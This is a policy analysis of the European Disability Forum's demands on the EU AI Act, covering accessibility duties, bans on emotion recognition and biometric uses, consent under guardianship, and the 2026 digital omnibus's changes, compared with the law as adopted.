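EDF says in its paper that the law should allow emotion recognition for research and for "use by individuals as assistive technologies". An autistic person might, for example, want help reading other people's faces. But EDF's formal demand, in both the summary and the main text, makes an exception only for research. An amendment that copied this demand would have banned a use that EDF wanted to protect.

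EDF also overstates the science when it says that no evidence supports AI-based emotion recognition. The review it quotes found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but that expressions vary too much between people and situations for anyone to read emotions from them reliably. That unreliability is a good reason to keep the technology away from employers and border guards, but a weaker reason to stop someone from choosing it as an aid, since that person can learn its limits and ignore its output. The data protection authorities wanted a ban with exceptions for health and research, which might have covered some assistive uses.

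EDF misread the joint opinion's position on policing, stating in a footnote that the authorities recommended forbidding the use of AI by law enforcement. They did want to prohibit polygraphs and predictions of whether someone will offend, and one paragraph suggests that other police uses in point 6 should be prohibited as well. But the same paragraph calls for precise and proportionate rules on police AI, which would be pointless if the police could not use it at all. Nor did the authorities propose a general ban on AI in hiring, education, credit scoring or public benefits. They called for a ban on all social scoring, including by companies, but otherwise wanted stricter conditions, so they did not support the largest part of EDF's list.

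### Consent, guardianship and privacy

EDF argued that existing data protection law leaves some disabled people unprotected. It said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require consent before an organisation processes the data of people who are "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". Many people with intellectual or psychosocial disabilities are under guardianship and cannot legally consent, so EDF concluded that they would be unable to stop AI systems from processing their data.

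EDF cites "Article 9.1 (c)" for this, but no such provision exists. The words come from Article 9(2)(c). Article 9(1) prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as health data, and Article 9(2) lists the exceptions. Exception (c) applies only where the processing is necessary to protect someone's vital interests and the person whose data is processed cannot consent. The usual example is a hospital that needs an unconscious patient's medical history. The exception would not let an employer or advertiser analyse the health data of everyone under guardianship.

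The GDPR applies to disabled people under guardianship as it does to anyone else, so EDF was wrong to tell the UN that it "does not protect persons with disabilities under guardianship". However, a guardian may consent to data processing that the person does not want, and the GDPR also allows much processing without anyone's consent. EDF could have based its argument on Article 12 of the CRPD, which recognises disabled people's equal legal capacity, but its position paper does not cite this article.

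EDF also wanted people to be able to refuse data collection by an AI system and still use the service. Such a right is reasonable when a website would record that a visitor uses a screen reader, because the site rarely needs that information. It cannot work for all data, since a captioning app has to process the speaker's voice.

### Datasets, checks, complaints and exports

EDF wanted companies to know less about individual users, but it also wanted AI developers to have better data on disabled people. If the training data for a self-driving car includes no wheelchair users, the car may fail to recognise them as pedestrians. EDF also said the data must come from disabled people themselves and not, for instance, from sighted people wearing blindfolds. Whittaker and colleagues describe a similar practice, in which workers label people in a dataset as disabled based on little more than a hunch.

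Better data, however, requires people to disclose their disabilities, and they have good reason not to. Whittaker and colleagues report that one participant in their workshop could not buy life insurance because of an anxiety disorder. EDF does not discuss this conflict between privacy and representation. It also proposes no legal requirement based on its argument about datasets, and asks only for funding and other incentives to involve disabled people in development.

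EDF objected to letting providers assess their own high-risk systems, because providers have a commercial interest in a favourable result. Both EDF and the data protection authorities wanted independent assessment to be the rule. But an independent assessor will look for disability bias only if the law requires it. Annex IV of the draft already required providers to document a system's accuracy for specific groups and how they had tested for potentially discriminatory impacts. EDF's position paper does not mention these tests. EDF could have asked for them to cover disability explicitly, a small amendment that might have helped a lot.

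EDF also wanted organisations to publish a human rights impact assessment, which would also cover accessibility, before using a high-risk system. This would have filled a gap, because the developer of a scoring tool cannot know how every employer or welfare office will apply it. If legislators had accepted all of EDF's bans, however, most of Annex III would have disappeared, leaving far fewer systems to assess. These demands therefore make most sense as a fallback in case the bans were rejected, though EDF does not present them that way.

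The draft gave people harmed by AI no right to complain or seek a remedy. EDF asked for both, with accessible procedures and a right for civil society groups to bring complaints on people's behalf. Collective complaints would be especially useful against hiring software, since one rejected applicant can rarely show a pattern of discrimination.

Finally, EDF wanted European companies to follow the same rules when their systems affect people outside the EU. EDF correctly said that a provider could avoid the draft's requirements by selling only abroad, but it was wrong to say the same of users, because the draft applied to users located in the EU wherever the affected people lived.

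### The joint statement of 30 November 2021

Later that month, EDF and nine other organisations, including EDRi and Access Now, published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), which had 114 signatories. It repeats EDF's demand on accessibility almost word for word, along with its demands on impact assessments and exports. It also cites the GDPR correctly and says only that the rules on people who cannot consent "may be insufficient" in certain contexts.

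The signatories proposed much narrower bans than EDF did. They wanted to prohibit remote biometric identification in public places, emotion recognition, some biometric categorisation, predictive policing, wider forms of social scoring, and the profiling of migrants where it restricts the right to seek asylum or makes procedures unfair. They did not ask for a ban on AI in hiring, education, credit scoring or decisions on benefits. Instead, they proposed adding healthcare and insurance to the high-risk list, which would have covered the examples that EDF's demand had missed. Their ban on emotion recognition had no exceptions, so assistive uses again went unprotected.

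The signatories wanted organisations to tell people when they were subject to a high-risk system and to explain its decisions in an accessible way. A disabled job applicant would at least have learned that software had scored her, and could have challenged the result. EDF did not explain why it had signed up to less than it had asked for a few weeks earlier. The most likely reasons are that a coalition this large could not agree on banning AI in hiring and education, and that the shorter list had a better chance in the Parliament.

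## What became of EDF's demands, 2022 to 2026

### Parliament, Council and the December 2023 deal

EDF took its demands to the European Parliament, where the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties handled the bill together and released a draft report on 20 April 2022. Two weeks later EDF, EDRi, Access Now and other groups compared it with their joint statement of November 2021. The European Disability Forum's *Civil society and EDF reacts to European Parliament's Artificial Intelligence Act draft* (2022) repeats their call for compulsory accessibility in all AI systems and adds a call for accessible notices, explanations, impact assessments and database entries. The groups also asked for a right for people to have decisions about them explained and a role for public interest organisations in enforcement, both of which were missing from the draft report.

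The European Disability Forum (2023) restated its own, longer list in a resolution that its board adopted on 1 April 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. The board added a warning that people could use generative AI to defraud or mislead disabled people. It also worded the bans more loosely. The position paper had cited particular points of Annex III, but the board now asked legislators to prohibit the use of AI by law enforcement, except for detecting deepfakes and evaluating evidence. Read literally, this ban would stop a police officer from using automatic captions to interview a deaf witness. The resolution refers back to the position paper for the exceptions, so the board probably meant much the same list as before.

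The resolution acknowledged that emotion recognition has assistive uses, which the position paper's formal demand had left out. It said that assistive tools should meet the same safeguards as research, including informed consent. It did not specify whose consent is required, so the safeguard is hard to apply when an autistic person wants help reading a stranger's face.

Agence Europe's *European Disability Forum calls on MEPs to ensure accessibility of artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that EDF made a last appeal on 8 May 2023, before the committees voted. This time EDF put accessibility first and asked that the AI Act refer to the European Accessibility Act (EAA).

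The position Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 required only high-risk systems to be accessible. The European Disability Forum was disappointed that no political group had tabled amendments to extend this duty to all systems. It also objected that the right to an explanation applied only to high-risk systems, that organisations could not file complaints, and that Parliament had not banned the profiling of migrants. It welcomed what it called a full ban on remote biometric recognition, but Parliament would still have let the police search recorded footage for suspects in serious crimes if a judge agreed.

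The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had settled its position in December 2022 and left accessibility as a voluntary commitment. The binding duty therefore came from Parliament. EDF had lobbied for such a duty since 2021 and may well have influenced it, but did not claim credit for the amendment when it commented on the vote. The CRPD also gave MEPs a reason to act regardless of EDF's lobbying.

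The institutions reached a deal in December 2023 and kept the duty for high-risk systems. In *AI Act agreement*, EDF called this a "partial win" and agreed with other civil society groups that the law did not go far enough to protect human rights.

### The demands and the adopted law

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table compares the regulation as originally adopted with the draft and the main demands of EDF and its partners.

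| Demand | Draft of 2021 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility of all AI systems | Voluntary codes of conduct | Duty for high-risk systems (Article 16(l)); voluntary codes for the rest (Article 95) |
| Accessible notices about chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition | In a recital only | Binding duty (Article 50(5)) |
| Accessibility checks in conformity assessments | None | None |
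| Independent assessment as the rule | Mostly self-assessment | Mostly self-assessment |
| Ban on 14 uses in Annex III | All high-risk | Mostly high-risk; ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Duty to inform people; high-risk for police and border authorities | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |
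| Ban on remote biometric identification in public places | Ban on live police use, with exceptions | Similar ban, with more safeguards; recorded footage high-risk |
| Ban on biometric categorisation | Duty to inform people | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation |
| Published impact assessment before use | None | Assessment by public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit scoring or life and health insurance systems (Article 27) |
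| Explanation of decisions | None | Right to an explanation for most Annex III systems (Article 86) |
| Complaints and remedies | None | Any person or organisation may complain to the authorities (Article 85) |
| Same rules for exported systems | No | No |

The final law left out most of the bans that EDF had asked for. Legislators also took one use that EDF wanted to ban, searching large datasets for crime patterns, off the high-risk list, though they kept profiling individuals during an investigation on it. They added life and health insurance and the triage of emergency patients to the list, so the law now covers some of the risks that EDF had described in 2021 but had not asked to ban.

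The adopted law's ban on biometric categorisation does not cover disability, although the data protection authorities had wanted it to. The law permits software that infers a disability from someone's movements or typing, but classes it as high-risk.

The rules on impact assessments have a similar gap. An ordinary private company that uses software to rank job applicants does not have to carry out an assessment, though EDF offered more evidence about hiring than about any other use. Public bodies must enter a summary of their findings in the EU database, but EDF wanted full publication.

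EDF did better on complaints. According to the European Parliament's summary, the June 2023 text gave individuals and groups of individuals the right to complain. Article 85 extends this right to any "natural or legal person", so EDF or one of its members can complain in its own name. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and the article provides no compensation for the person harmed.

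The duty to make notices accessible is a small, clear gain. It corrects the mismatch that EDF pointed out in 2021, and it has applied since 2 August 2026.

### How much Article 16(l) requires

Article 16(l) requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that those systems meet accessibility requirements "in accordance with" the Web Accessibility Directive and the EAA. EDF and at least one law firm interpret this provision differently, and the value of EDF's partial win depends on which interpretation is correct.

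In *A disability-inclusive Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), EDF's AI policy officer, Noori, takes it to mean that every high-risk system must be accessible. On this reading, the two directives supply the technical requirements, and the AI Act specifies which systems must meet them. For example, software that recruiters use to rank candidates would have to work with a screen reader, even though the EAA does not cover such software.

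The law firm Hogan Lovells advises in *EU AI Act* that the requirements apply where a high-risk system already falls within the scope of EU accessibility law, for example in consumer banking, online shopping and self-service terminals. On that reading, few of the uses in Annex III would have an accessibility duty. Credit scoring in a bank's consumer app or a benefits system on a public authority's website might have one, but software bought by a private employer or university usually would not.

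EDF's reading fits the provision's purpose better. In Recital 80, EU legislators wrote that universal design should give full and equal access to everyone AI might affect, and that providers must therefore comply fully with accessibility requirements, "including" the two directives. On the law firm's reading, Article 16(l) would mostly repeat companies' existing duties, though it would add the AI Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

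The wording is still open to doubt, because "in accordance with" a directive could easily include the limits on its scope, and the Web Accessibility Directive applies only to public bodies' websites and apps. There would be little doubt if Article 16(l) had cited only Annex I of the EAA, which has no list of products. EDF got the reference to the EAA that it asked for in May 2023, but that reference may not extend the EAA's requirements to any new product.

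Noori also writes that developers must apply universal design from the outset, but that principle comes from Recital 80 and creates no separate duty.

Enforcement is weaker than EDF wanted on either reading. A conformity assessment tests a system against the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which cover matters such as data and human oversight. The accessibility duty, Article 16(l), is in Section 3, so a provider can complete the assessment without anyone checking accessibility. An authority can investigate and fine the provider later, but probably only after a disabled person has run into the problem.

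### Systems that providers declare not high-risk

The draft treated every system used for a purpose in Annex III as high-risk. Under Article 6(3) of the adopted Act, a provider may decide that such a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for a later assessment. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system.

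A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. Software that scores job applicants on their likely performance therefore does not qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

The exception matters for simpler tools because the accessibility duty applies only to high-risk systems. Suppose a private university buys software that collects applicants' certificates and sorts them for admissions staff. The software doesn't evaluate anyone, so its provider can reasonably call it preparatory. But if a blind applicant cannot use the upload page, her application may never reach the staff. Authorities can overrule a provider that misclassifies its system, but here the classification would be correct. Under Article 6(3), the classification depends on how a system affects decisions, regardless of whether people can use it. EDF had originally objected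 to sorting systems by risk for this reason.

### The implementation guide, the Commission's guidelines and the standards

EDF published Noori's guide in October 2024 to help its member organisations monitor the Act in their own countries. It advises them to offer their expertise to the authorities, support people who ask for explanations, and collect testimony about systems that do not work. It also warns that the police and migration authorities will register their high-risk systems in a part of the database that the public cannot see.

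The guide has some better evidence than the position paper. Researchers at Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology evaluated a chatbot on the national health advice service and found that people with various disabilities could not use it properly. This finding supports EDF's argument for a universal rule, since a chatbot that only gives general health advice would probably not be high-risk. The foundation Eticas tested an algorithm that estimates age from faces and found that it judged some people with Down's syndrome to be 16 years younger or 23 years older than they were. But the guide also repeats the position paper's overstated claim about HireVue.

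The second edition of *A guide to monitor implementation in your country* (Noori, 2025) covers the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, which interpret the bans but do not bind the courts. According to the guidelines, inferring sadness from a worker's face is emotion recognition and therefore illegal at work, but detecting pain or fatigue is not emotion recognition. An employer could therefore still use a camera that detects tired drivers. Such a camera may prevent accidents, but it could also expose a chronic illness that a driver had kept private.

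Noori also points to Hungary, where the government threatened in 2025 to use facial recognition to identify people at the Budapest Pride parade. EDF had wanted to ban both live and later identification, but the AI Act's ban covers only live identification, so the police could record the parade and search the footage afterwards.

The guide recommends the technical standards EN 301 549, which sets accessibility requirements for digital products and services, and EN 17161, which describes how an organisation should manage accessible design. Developers can use both now, but the edition of EN 301 549 that Noori links to dates from 2021 and supports the Web Accessibility Directive. It predates the Commission's request for standards under the EAA, so following it does not give a company the EAA's presumption of conformity. The Commission was still promising to follow up that request in a 2026 text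 on disability rights up to 2030, published by the Council of the European Union.

### The digital omnibus

The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. Article 16(l) now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

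The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. These are fair reasons to delay requirements on data quality or robustness, for which developers lacked agreed tests, but weaker reasons to delay accessibility requirements, because businesses had been applying Annex I of the EAA to other products since June 2025. Legislators could have kept the original date for accessibility, but only if they also kept it for the rules that define a high-risk system.

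In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes* (2026), EDF objects that AI will continue to shape decisions about jobs, education and benefits without the promised safeguards. The omnibus did not postpone one of these safeguards, the right to an explanation under Article 86. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027, so a rejected applicant probably cannot use it before then.

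The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay, although EDF does not list it among its objections. A provider that has sold even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those sold to private companies have no such deadline. A private employer could legally buy an inaccessible recruitment tool in 2029 if the tool was already on the market in 2027.

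The omnibus also leaves AI in machinery to the machinery rules. The Commission must add AI requirements to those rules by August 2028, but it does not have to reflect Article 16(l) in them. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit duties that overlap with existing product law, but not those in Article 16.

#### Sensitive data and equality bodies

EDF's longest objection concerns data about disability. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, including health data, to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to the organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of all other AI. They do not need consent from the people whose data they process. EDF fears that companies will collect such data on a large scale and decide for themselves when they need it. It also fears that disabled people will supply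 valuable recordings of their voices or signing without payment or control over the recordings.

Article 4a has stricter limits than this suggests. An organisation may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data would be inadequate. It must not pass the data on, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. A company could not use the article to build a new sign-language product. The change could also help employers check their software for disability bias, which they cannot do without knowing which applicants are disabled. EDF's objection about supervision is stronger, because organisations must record their reasons but do not need approval before they start.

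The omnibus also changes how equality bodies, the national authorities that deal with discrimination, get documents about high-risk systems. The original Act let them ask a provider or user directly. They must now go through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act much as it would product safety law. EDF worries that this authority will delay or filter requests and knows little about discrimination. The authority must act without undue delay, and equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws, as EDF acknowledges. The change will therefore do the most damage in countries where those other powers are weak.

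#### Training and registration

Organisations now only have to take measures that help their staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it sufficiently. EDF gives the example of an official deciding on disability benefits who does not feel confident enough to question the software's recommendation.

Providers that use Article 6(3) to declare a system not high-risk must still register it, and EDF's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* counts this as an important safeguard that survived. But the omnibus removed the requirements to summarise why the provider considers the system not high-risk and to list the member states where it is available. EDF's guide had told national organisations to search the database for systems used in their own country, but entries for these systems may no longer show where they are available.
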